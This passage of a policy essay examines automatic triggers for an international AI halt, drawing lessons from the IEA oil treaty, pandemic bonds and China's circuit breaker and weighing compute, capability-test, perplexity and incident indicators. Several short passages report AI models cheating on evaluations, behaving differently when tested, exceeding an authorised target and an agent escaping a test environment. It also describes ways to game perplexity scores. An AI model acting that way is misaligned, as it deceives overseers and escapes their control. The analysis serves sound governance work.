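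By then the members had begun to work around it. When Iraq and Iran went to war in September 1980, the members adopted informal sharing for shortages below 7% and agreed to use their stocks flexibly. In July 1984 the Board turned this practice into a standing procedure, known as CERM, for early, coordinated use of stocks with or without the sharing system. The treaty's trigger remained in force as a backup.

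Flexible practice could also be slow. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and two months later Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (1990) complained that the IEA had again looked for a shortage and found none. The same editorial called the 7% threshold arbitrary and loosely measured, and predicted that Japan and Germany would probably resist sharing. The agency activated a contingency plan on 17 January 1991, as fighting began, more than five months after the invasion. By the IEA's figures, the plan was to supply 2.5 million barrels a day, including about 2.1 million from stocks.

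### March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, soon nearly stopped. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *IEA members agree to release emergency oil reserves amid Mideast conflict* (2026), cites the IEA's estimate that exports through the strait had fallen below 10% of their earlier volume. Before the war, about 20 million barrels a day, roughly a fifth of the world's oil, had passed through it, according to Ada Derana's *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of oil* (2026). On 9 March Brent crude, the international benchmark, came close to $120 a barrel.

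The G7 energy ministers met by video on 10 March, and the IEA's members held an extraordinary meeting the same day. On 11 March the 32 members agreed unanimously to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves. The previous record was about 183 million, in two stages after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

According to The Business Times' *IEA announces record release of strategic stocks in response to Iran war*, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced that Japan would act before formal IEA approval and start releasing reserves as early as 16 March. A European Union diplomat told reporters that the pressure for a release had come mainly from Washington. The US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, welcomed the plan but denied that the world was short of energy, calling the disruption a temporary transit problem.

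The members agreed on the total more easily than they got the oil to market. They set no common timetable, and each released its share at a pace that suited its own circumstances. In a later statement the IEA (2026) listed contributions of 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. About 28 million of the 426 million was extra production rather than stocks. Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026) reports that the members had released about 325 million barrels by 7 October, an average of about 1.5 million a day over 210 days. By 15 October they had released only 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), and the Governing Board agreed to speed up the rest.

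The decision came 11 days after the war began, but carrying it out had taken more than seven months and was still incomplete. A quicker trigger would have done little to speed up that second stage.

### Why the members voted

The IEA called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, and the treaty already had a threshold for such an event. Explanations of why the members voted anyway rest partly on inference. The GAO noted in 1981 that the Board did not transcribe its meetings or publish its conclusions.

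The threshold may not have been crossed. A 90% cut in traffic through the strait would remove about 18% of the world's oil, far above both thresholds if the loss fell evenly across countries. But the treaty counts only the oil available to members. Several members are large producers, and China and India, both big buyers of Gulf oil, are outside the group. Tankers that had left the Gulf before the war were also still arriving. The Secretariat could have based a finding on an expected loss, but it would have had to defend an estimate. The IEA did not mention any finding in its statement on members' contributions.

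The formal measures also did not fit what governments wanted. Activation would have required every member to cut consumption by 7% or 10% and share oil under a formula, but not to release stocks, which was the step ministers and traders were discussing. A government trying to lower petrol prices had little reason to start with compulsory cuts in driving.

The treaty's strong default may have discouraged its use. Once the Secretariat makes a finding, governments that object must gather about 23 votes within days or accept the cuts. If they fail and then refuse to comply, the whole system loses credibility, so a cautious Secretariat has reason not to make the finding. The undated Oil & Gas Journal editorial expected the agency to remain reluctant to act because members might refuse to share oil under stress. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA marks 25th anniversary with expanded role* points out that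 the finding belongs to the Executive Director, whom the Governing Board appoints. Governments therefore choose the person who makes a finding, even though they cannot easily vote it down.

The main weakness the oil treaty reveals in automatic triggers is that they depend on someone making the finding that sets them off. The treaty makes activation hard to block, but leaves the finding to an official who depends on the members. As far as the IEA's own history shows, no government ever had to muster the special majority needed to block activation, because the procedure never got that far. An AI treaty with the same design would need to specify what happens if the indicator crosses the threshold and nobody certifies it. It could let any party's inspectors make the finding, or treat missing data as a crossing.

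### For and against the flexible practice

The IEA's members have good reasons to prefer their flexible practice. It has produced six collective actions, while the formal system has produced none. It let them respond in 1980, when imbalances were well below 7% but could still have pushed up prices. It also lets them choose a remedy after they have seen the problem, and in 2026 they chose a release more than twice as large as any before it. The official history describes the case-by-case approach as acceptable, and the agency now expects consultations on a collective action to take only a couple of days.

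A decision that every member supports also has a legitimacy that a formula lacks, since no government can complain that others imposed it. The formal system has been useful even without being activated. According to the IEA, members use the system's trained staff, emergency data and reporting habits in every crisis, and its threshold serves as a fallback if talks fail.

The flexible practice was no slower in 2026 than the formal system would have been. If the Secretariat had made a finding on the first day of the war, the treaty would have allowed until 8 March to activate the system and until 23 March to begin the cuts. The members voted on 11 March, and Japan planned to start on 16 March.

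One argument against flexible responses is that in 1990, members who were free to choose their response took no action for five months, until a war began. Flexible responses also depend on the priorities of the strongest member. Washington pressed for the 2026 release, and a release it opposed would have had little chance, since it holds 40% of the promised barrels. And the members made no lasting promise to each other about speed, so each of the 32 decided how fast to release its oil.

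For an AI halt, the six successes are weaker evidence than they look. Governments like releasing stocks because it gives voters cheaper fuel at little immediate cost and helps every member, whichever country acts. The formal system would have required them to cut consumption and send oil abroad, and they never let it run. An AI halt would also require sacrifice. IEA members are also mostly allies who face the same foreign suppliers, whereas the United States and China would be halting each other. A unanimous vote within 11 days is much harder to imagine when one side believes it is ahead.

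The rule has never been activated, which shows that a treaty can contain an automatic trigger for fifty years without giving other governments any evidence that it would work. This doesn't prove that governments would have defied the rule, since they may have had better options each time, as the official history maintains.

### Pandemic bonds

Some automatic triggers have fired. After foreign money arrived late in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017. The bonds paid investors high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose part or all of their money, and the Bank would give what they lost to poor countries fighting the disease.

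For Ebola and related viruses, the first payment required at least 250 confirmed deaths, including at least 20 in a second country. For a coronavirus, it required that at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, that the virus had killed at least 250 people in the eligible countries, including at least 20 in each of two or more of them, and that cases were still growing. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the conditions against official figures, so neither the Bank nor the investors could decide the outcome.

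A second Ebola epidemic tested the rule in 2018, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By June 2020 it had killed more than 2,200 people, nine times the number needed for the first payment. But only a handful died across the border in Uganda, far short of the 20 required, and the bonds paid nothing. The second-country condition was meant to separate international threats from local ones, but as a result, containing the virus at the border prevented a payment. A separate cash fund, which officials could spend at their discretion, sent about $60 million to the Congo. In *Nature* in 2019, the economist Olga Jonas, formerly of the World Bank, criticised the bonds as designed to fail in Ebola outbreaks.

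AIR Worldwide confirmed on 17 April 2020 that Covid-19 had met the conditions. By then, 78 days had passed since the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, and the recorded death toll had reached about 150,000. The payout was about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each. The bonds matured that July, and the World Bank did not replace them.

The delay was deliberate. The 12-week wait and the minimum death counts protected investors from losing money over a false alarm, but they also meant that help reached patients later. An automatic trigger can be only as quick as the conditions its drafters accept. An AI treaty whose parties feared false alarms might likewise require confirmed harm in two countries or three months of data, which would make its trigger useless in an incident that lasted two days.

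Pandemic bonds were better protected against manipulation than a trigger based on tests of AI models would be. Investors could not influence the death count. A government could, by testing too little or delaying its reports, but its motives were mixed because a high count brought in money and also deterred trade and tourism. A developer whose model is being tested would have reason to avoid a halt but no similar reason to trigger one.

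The bonds also avoided the problem that stalled the oil treaty. Investors had already paid in 2017, so the payout in April 2020 didn't depend on anyone's willingness to pay. The money was held in an account, and the rule only determined who received it. A halt could copy this to some extent if states put part of the means of control beyond their own reach in advance, for example by giving inspectors the keys that keep large clusters running. This is harder with chips than with cash, since a state can usually seize back anything on its own territory.

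### China's circuit breaker

Stock exchanges have the fastest automatic triggers of the three. A circuit breaker suspends trading when prices fall too far, to give investors time to think. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would end it for the day.

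The rule halted trading on the first trading day, Monday 4 January. The index fell 5% in the early afternoon, and trading paused for 15 minutes. Within a few minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7% and the exchanges closed. On Thursday 7 January the index fell 5% soon after the opening, and the fall reached 7% almost as soon as the pause ended. The whole session lasted less than half an hour, including the pause. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the circuit breaker from the next day, after four trading days in use.

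The regulator blamed investors for rushing to sell. It did not blame the breaker for the whole fall, but it acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which some investors sold early as the index neared the threshold and so drove it down faster. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this mechanism in a 1994 model. Traders who expect the market to close sell sooner than they otherwise would, and if enough of them do so, a closure becomes more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, a breaker raises volatility, and as the price approaches the threshold, the chance of hitting it grows faster than it would without a breaker.

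The speed of the second fall on both days fits this account. After the first pause, everyone knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them trading until the next morning. But there was also bad news, as the central bank had set the yuan sharply lower on 7 January and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Two days are also very little evidence. As a rough comparison, after the suspension the index rose on 8 January, then fell about 5% on 11 January and about 6% on 26 January. Neither fall reached 7%, as the magnet effect would predict when traders had no closure to fear, though different news on those days could also explain it.

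The design of China's circuit breaker probably made things worse, because its two levels were only 2 percentage points apart and left no room for the market to steady after the first pause. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. The 6 points between the first two levels left enough room in March 2020, when the S&P 500 hit the first level on four days and never reached the second.

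An AI halt with several levels could repeat the Chinese mistake. If a mild restriction took effect just below the threshold for a full halt, developers would take it as a warning to finish quickly. They have more to gain from rushing than shareholders do, because a completed model survives the halt. Suppose a company needs another 30 days on 50,000 chips to complete a training run, and the indicator looks likely to cross the threshold in 20 days. If the company can find another 50,000 chips and use them efficiently, it finishes in 15 days. The threshold would then have sped up the work it was meant to stop, a form of Goodhart's law that affects the timing of the danger rather than its measurement.

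Developers would have less reason to rush training runs before a halt if the treaty applied retroactively. It could forbid the use of any model whose training ended in, say, the 90 days before activation, much as tax authorities sometimes apply a new rule from the day it was announced. The treaty could also require a count of the chips assigned to a run when it begins, and notice before anyone adds more. Both measures rely on inspectors who can tell when a run started and ended, and the first would punish some developers who had not rushed.

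The Chinese circuit breaker closed the exchanges once the index crossed the line, and no minister had to agree, but the regulator abolished it in one evening. The oil treaty's members, by contrast, have kept their trigger on the books since 1974 and never let it fire. An automatic rule therefore still depends on people who are willing to leave it alone after it has harmed their interests. A national regulator can abolish its own rule openly and at once, whereas the parties to an AI treaty could argue for months over whether a member that ignored a halt had broken the rule or shown that it was a bad one.

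## What an automatic AI trigger could measure

The oil treaty measured lost barrels, and the 1979 price shock did damage without crossing the treaty's threshold. There is no unit for an AI model's danger, so an automatic trigger would have to measure something that tends to rise with it, such as the compute used in a training run, a test score or the number of harmful incidents. The treaty body would want that measurement before a dangerous training run ends, and from someone who gains nothing by changing it. In late 2026 the early measurements come from the developers, and outsiders usually get theirs after the model is finished.

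### Training compute

A run's training compute is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster of 50,000 of them working at 40% of that speed would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days and 10²⁶ in about two months. The developer can calculate this before switching the cluster on, so compute can give earlier warning than any other indicator. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier AI requires compute, and that governments can control compute by tracking where the hardware goes or by building limits into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to tests as the main trigger because a test can only find dangers that somebody thought to look for.

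The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which focus on verification and leave the threshold open. The table shows the other four, including one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and adds an older draft treaty from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The two Miotti rows are separate proposals.

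| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Cluster speed banned above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Miotti, as listed in *How to Catch a GPU* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. Their ban would already cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Al Ramiah figure is less strict than the table suggests, because the text describes 10²⁵ as a ceiling that developers can cross but that brings closer scrutiny when they do.

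A limit on cluster speed gives inspectors time. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, a run needs at least 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 10¹⁹ it needs more than three years. Scher and colleagues apply the same idea to small clusters and would monitor any with more than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

These figures would all go out of date if better algorithms kept cutting compute needs at the 3-fold to 60-fold yearly rates that Barnett cites. Suppose a standby agreement sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and governments activate it three years later. At the low rate, a model trained at the limit would then be as capable as one that took 27 times as much compute when the limit was set (3³). At the high rate, the factor is 216,000 (60³). The high rate may not last three years, but even at the low rate the limit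 would let through models its drafters meant to stop. Monitoring has the same problem. Scher and colleagues require no monitoring below 10²² FLOP, and a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below that line after about four years at the low rate, or little more than one at the high rate. Barnett's endpoint is a dangerous model that somebody could train on a single consumer graphics card, at which point governing AI through compute would probably stop working.

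Drafters could write the decline into the treaty by dividing the limit by some factor each year, but they would have to pick a factor between 3 and 60. Miotti's draft instead has the parties review the thresholds at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches the previous best score on a broad set of tests with less compute. That is probably the best of the three methods, though any weakness in the tests would also affect the compute limit.

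Some regulators instead face pressure to raise their compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and it cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. A regulator who wants to examine only the few largest models has to keep raising the threshold, while a treaty meant to hold capability down has to keep lowering it. Governments that used the EU's figure to trigger a halt would also face the pressure to raise it.

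According to the same paper, no jurisdiction independently checks that developers report their compute accurately and disclose every run. The paper lists distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one), fine-tuning and training across several sites as ways around a threshold. Definitions can also leave gaps. Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit operations, but developers often train with faster 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so on a literal reading a very large run at that precision would contain almost no FLOP.

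*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concludes that a compute threshold should identify models for closer examination but should not alone decide what happens to them. That suits a two-step trigger, in which a large training run sets off tests and the test results set off the halt. Even the first step needs protection from political reversal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

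### Capability tests

A treaty could activate a halt when some model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passed 40 hours, a working week. The time horizon is a single number that anyone can understand, but METR's measurements have not been steady enough for such a threshold. With the set of tasks it used in the first half of 2026, METR called any value above 16 hours unreliable. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, to bracket the model's ability from both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

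Evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a second weakness in June 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how evaluators scored the runs in which it cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Whether the 40-hour trigger fired would therefore have depended on the scoring rule. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports METR's latest estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes more than nine months, and going from 11.3 to 270 takes about sixteen.

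A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown that it can do the work. But a halt trigger is meant to detect danger, and a model that finds and exploits flaws nobody told it about may be more dangerous than one that completes the task as intended. The treaty's drafters would have to choose between the two rules before anyone knew which model their choice would affect.

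METR has since added longer tasks, and according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a human about a week. But METR says in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Each time models outgrow the tasks, the trigger can't measure further gains until evaluators build harder ones. Drafters could treat a score above the measurable range as crossing the threshold, which would give developers a reason to help pay for harder tests. But that rule would also halt training whenever evaluators fell behind, whether or not the model was dangerous.

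Measuring performance on real work would avoid some of these problems, but only developers have the records. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart exaggerates progress, and he notes that Anthropic has released much less. A treaty body could apply such a measure evenly only if every developer had to hand over the same records.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into game-like environments without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with another, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The lower score came from the standard harness of ARC Prize, which runs the test and deletes the model's reasoning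 after each move so that it can compare companies fairly. The other harness let Astra keep its reasoning.

The lower score gives a fairer comparison between companies, but a trigger should arguably use the higher one, because users will run the model with its memory intact and the danger depends on what it can do then. OpenAI chose the 99.9% score for its launch announcement, when a high score helped to sell the product. If a score of 80% activated a halt, the company would have an incentive to prefer the standard harness. A treaty could require evaluators to use the best available harness, but a month after the test someone may find a better one that pushes the unchanged model over the threshold.

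Tests also come late, because evaluators normally get a model when its training is complete or nearly complete, and the evaluation then takes at least another week. Testing models during training would give earlier but somewhat less accurate results. A model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so a low score does not prove that its capability is low.

### Perplexity

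The newest candidate measures how well a model predicts text. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The usual score for this skill is perplexity, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model gave the three correct tokens in a test passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The product of the three is 0.1, its cube root is 0.464, and the perplexity is 1/0.464, or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 0.77.

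Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers use perplexity scores to agree on limits. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives models' scores on text that OpenAI keeps out of training, in this case its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Advanced abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but cannot say what they will be. If the scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is only about a 6% drop in perplexity, so a trigger would need very precise measurement.

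He wants developers to commit not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. His proposal sets conditions for both stopping and resuming, which few halt proposals do. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. OpenAI now supports limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would be loosened as safety methods and human abilities improve. It would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and would let developers pass the first threshold only if people can still monitor the models. It concedes that applying such standards will take some judgement.

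Neither text is ready to serve as a trigger. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that the later statement also contains no first limit, penalty or provision for checking compliance.

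Perplexity still has two advantages. A developer can compute it throughout pretraining, long before the model is ready for use. It also holds up better than compute as algorithms improve. If a new technique achieves the same prediction skill with a tenth of the compute, a model could stay under a compute limit, but its perplexity would still reflect its skill. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes this point to a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity.

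Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining. And some of any text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, small improvements in the score would go with larger leaps in ability, so a limit set there would have to be more precise than elsewhere, even though scores there are the hardest to interpret.

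Scores per token are not comparable between companies whose software divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 100 for each. If one company's software cuts the passage into 130 tokens, its model scores 100/130, or 0.77. If the other's cuts it into 160, its model scores 0.63 and would fall below a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone. Microsoft has already scored its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, and that score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because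 both companies use the same token scheme. But Suleyman called Microsoft's access to that test set a special case, so other developers would need a common test set.

A more serious problem is that perplexity does not capture gains from training after pretraining. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, by Lee's figures. Almost all of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other methods applied after pretraining. A perplexity trigger would not have activated at any point in those years. OpenAI changed its token scheme during that time, which may distort the graph, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts that, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

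Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that someone could trivially game it by deliberately spoiling a model's performance on a known text. A treaty body could guard against that by keeping its test text secret and running the test itself, though Goodhart's law would still apply to some extent. It would also have to fix the token scheme, since a developer that cut the passage above into 110 tokens could report 0.91, GPT-4's score.

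It remains unclear where to set the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Developers learned which capabilities came with a score of 0.76 by building a model that reached it. They will learn about 0.70 in the same way unless they stop first, in which case nobody will find out whether the alarm was false.

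### Automation of AI research

If AI systems start to improve their successors, progress could move faster than any treaty's procedures, so a trigger might measure how much AI research the systems already do. Anthropic has such an index. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude "leads" when it directs the work and humans supervise.

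The figure is rising fast enough to make any threshold awkward. A treaty threshold of 10% would have looked remote in February, and Claude had passed it by August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the system under assessment was also the assessor. The company also wrote the definition, and only it holds the records. Today a high figure supports Anthropic's argument that the industry needs to slow down. If a high figure could stop its training, the company could lower it without falsifying anything, by having a person sign off on each project plan and counting that person as the leader.

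An average over all research may also be the wrong thing to measure. Pachocki expects that AI could cause a sudden change without replacing researchers at every stage, by contributing to the search for better pretraining methods. He thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. The share of research that AI leads could then still be modest when the important idea arrived. But *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even full automation of AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence, in which case a high reading would set off a false alarm.

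METR has built an outside measure called the "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which a human and an AI agent get the same improvement for their money. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. It estimated from interviews that a human needs about 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each per run.

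The estimated horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The measure has merits for a treaty because outsiders can run it and it gives a sum of money instead of a pass or fail. But it covers one small contest, rests on a very uncertain estimate of human costs and is weak evidence about research on models that cost billions to train. METR's figures also predate the newest models, which may do far better.

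### Incidents

A trigger could instead respond to incidents. Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* summarises a 2026 preprint by Francesca Gomez and colleagues, who designed a sequence of eight criteria. The first two ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls outside the scheme, as military uses do. The sequence then lists events that governments should escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft or leakage of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. In each case, there is little time to intervene and no single party can see the whole chain of events.

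Other incidents go through slower checks. The assessors decide whether to treat an event alone or as part of a pattern, and rate its severity on a five-level scale. If the harm falls below the threshold, they ask whether several countries are needed to contain it, and whether it is irreversible and has effects abroad. Near misses can justify an alert if they reveal a weakness that other developers share.

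The design is meant for an international response, which might be only a warning and some shared data. A halt is a much bigger step, so a list fit for alerts would be too broad for it. "Loss of developer control" could cover both an agent that leaves its test environment for ten minutes and one that copies itself onto foreign servers. The military exclusion is also awkward for a halt treaty, because the parties would worry most about each other's armed forces.

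Detecting harm from AI is the harder problem. A developer may notice that somebody has copied its weights, but it will seldom see how they are used. The victims of an attack may not know that an AI model was involved. Gomez and colleagues compared their scheme with the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and found that a rule that waits for confirmed harm will usually catch such cases only after severe, irreversible damage has spread. The pandemic bonds had the same flaw, since they paid out only after deaths had been counted. The EU AI Act can also require legal findings, such as whether an incident infringed fundamental rights, that are impractical to make under time pressure.

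Some harms never appear in any developer's records. The real cases the team worked through included state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists detected. A treaty body would need a channel to those agencies, which would have to be willing to share what they knew with a body that included their rivals. An incident trigger is also the most open to provocation, since a state that wanted a halt could help cause an incident. But an incident is the only one of these indicators that shows danger directly, and governments may find it easier to explain a halt to voters after an attack than after a measurement has fallen from 0.71 to 0.69.

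### Company thresholds

Developers already have their own triggers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's equivalent, a model that reaches a defined level of capability needs stronger security and tighter deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Each company tests its own models, judges whether they have reached that level and decides what to do.

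OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. According to Business Standard, this means the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. During testing, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI still released the model to its customers in stages within days, but limited the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

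In its defence, OpenAI describes Astra as its most aligned model yet on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to build a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is evidence that OpenAI dealt with a failure it knew about, though it designed and scored the test itself. Altman and Brockman also argue that smarter AI helps to defend against cyber threats, and that building it remains imperative.

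Later that month, OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent escaped from a test environment. It says the pause came at "a real competitive cost". So the company halted because of an incident, rather than because its model had crossed the most serious threshold it had written down. It concludes that developers need shared standards so that the cautious ones don't fall behind.

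Anthropic had reached a different conclusion in its revised policy, which took effect on 24 February. The revision dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a rival, arguing that stopping alone would leave frontier development to others. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

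The argument is reasonable for a single company, and a treaty that bound its rivals would answer much of it. But Anthropic could drop the pledge without anyone's consent, just as China's regulator could abolish its circuit breaker, because each had the power to revise its own threshold. Amodei's later call to pace frontier AI development does not bind the company either. The prospectus for its share sale, which thezvi quotes, says the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

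## Delegated triggers: the WHO Director-General and an AI counterpart

AI developers judge under their own safety frameworks whether the models they want to sell have crossed a danger threshold. A delegated trigger gives that judgement to an official with no commercial interest in them. The Director-General of WHO has held such a power since 2007, when the International Health Regulations took effect in nearly every state. Directors-General have declared a public health emergency of international concern at least nine times. One declaration came within two days of the first official notice, and another came after almost a year.

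### How WHO declares an emergency

The process usually starts when a government's health ministry learns of an outbreak. The ministry has 48 hours to assess whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these four conditions are met, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a single case is enough. WHO can also ask a government to verify a report from another source, such as a newspaper or a doctor, and the government must then send a first reply within 24 hours.

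The Director-General applies a three-part legal definition. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. Before declaring an emergency, he has to consult the government of the country where the outbreak is happening. If they agree, he can do so at once and ask experts afterwards what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he must hear the experts first.

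For each event, the Director-General assembles an Emergency Committee of experts from a standing roster. One member should be a nominee of the affected state. The Director-General alone makes the decision, but must weigh the committee's advice along with the government's information, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic.

A declaration has little legal force. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as non-binding advice and which lapse after three months unless he extends them. A government that goes further, for example by refusing entry to travellers, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours but faces no penalty if the reasons are poor. During an Ebola epidemic, for example, WHO asked the two affected countries to screen departing travellers and monitor every contact of a patient for 21 days, and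 it did not recommend that anyone suspend flights (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Under a standby agreement, an AI official's finding would stop an industry rather than only activate advice.

### Five emergencies

The table shows four outbreaks in which the same procedure ran differently, plus the Ebola epidemic of 2018–20, for which the committee's reasoning is unusually well documented.

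| Emergency | First official notice | Declaration | Days between | Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour at its first meeting |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against three times, then in favour |
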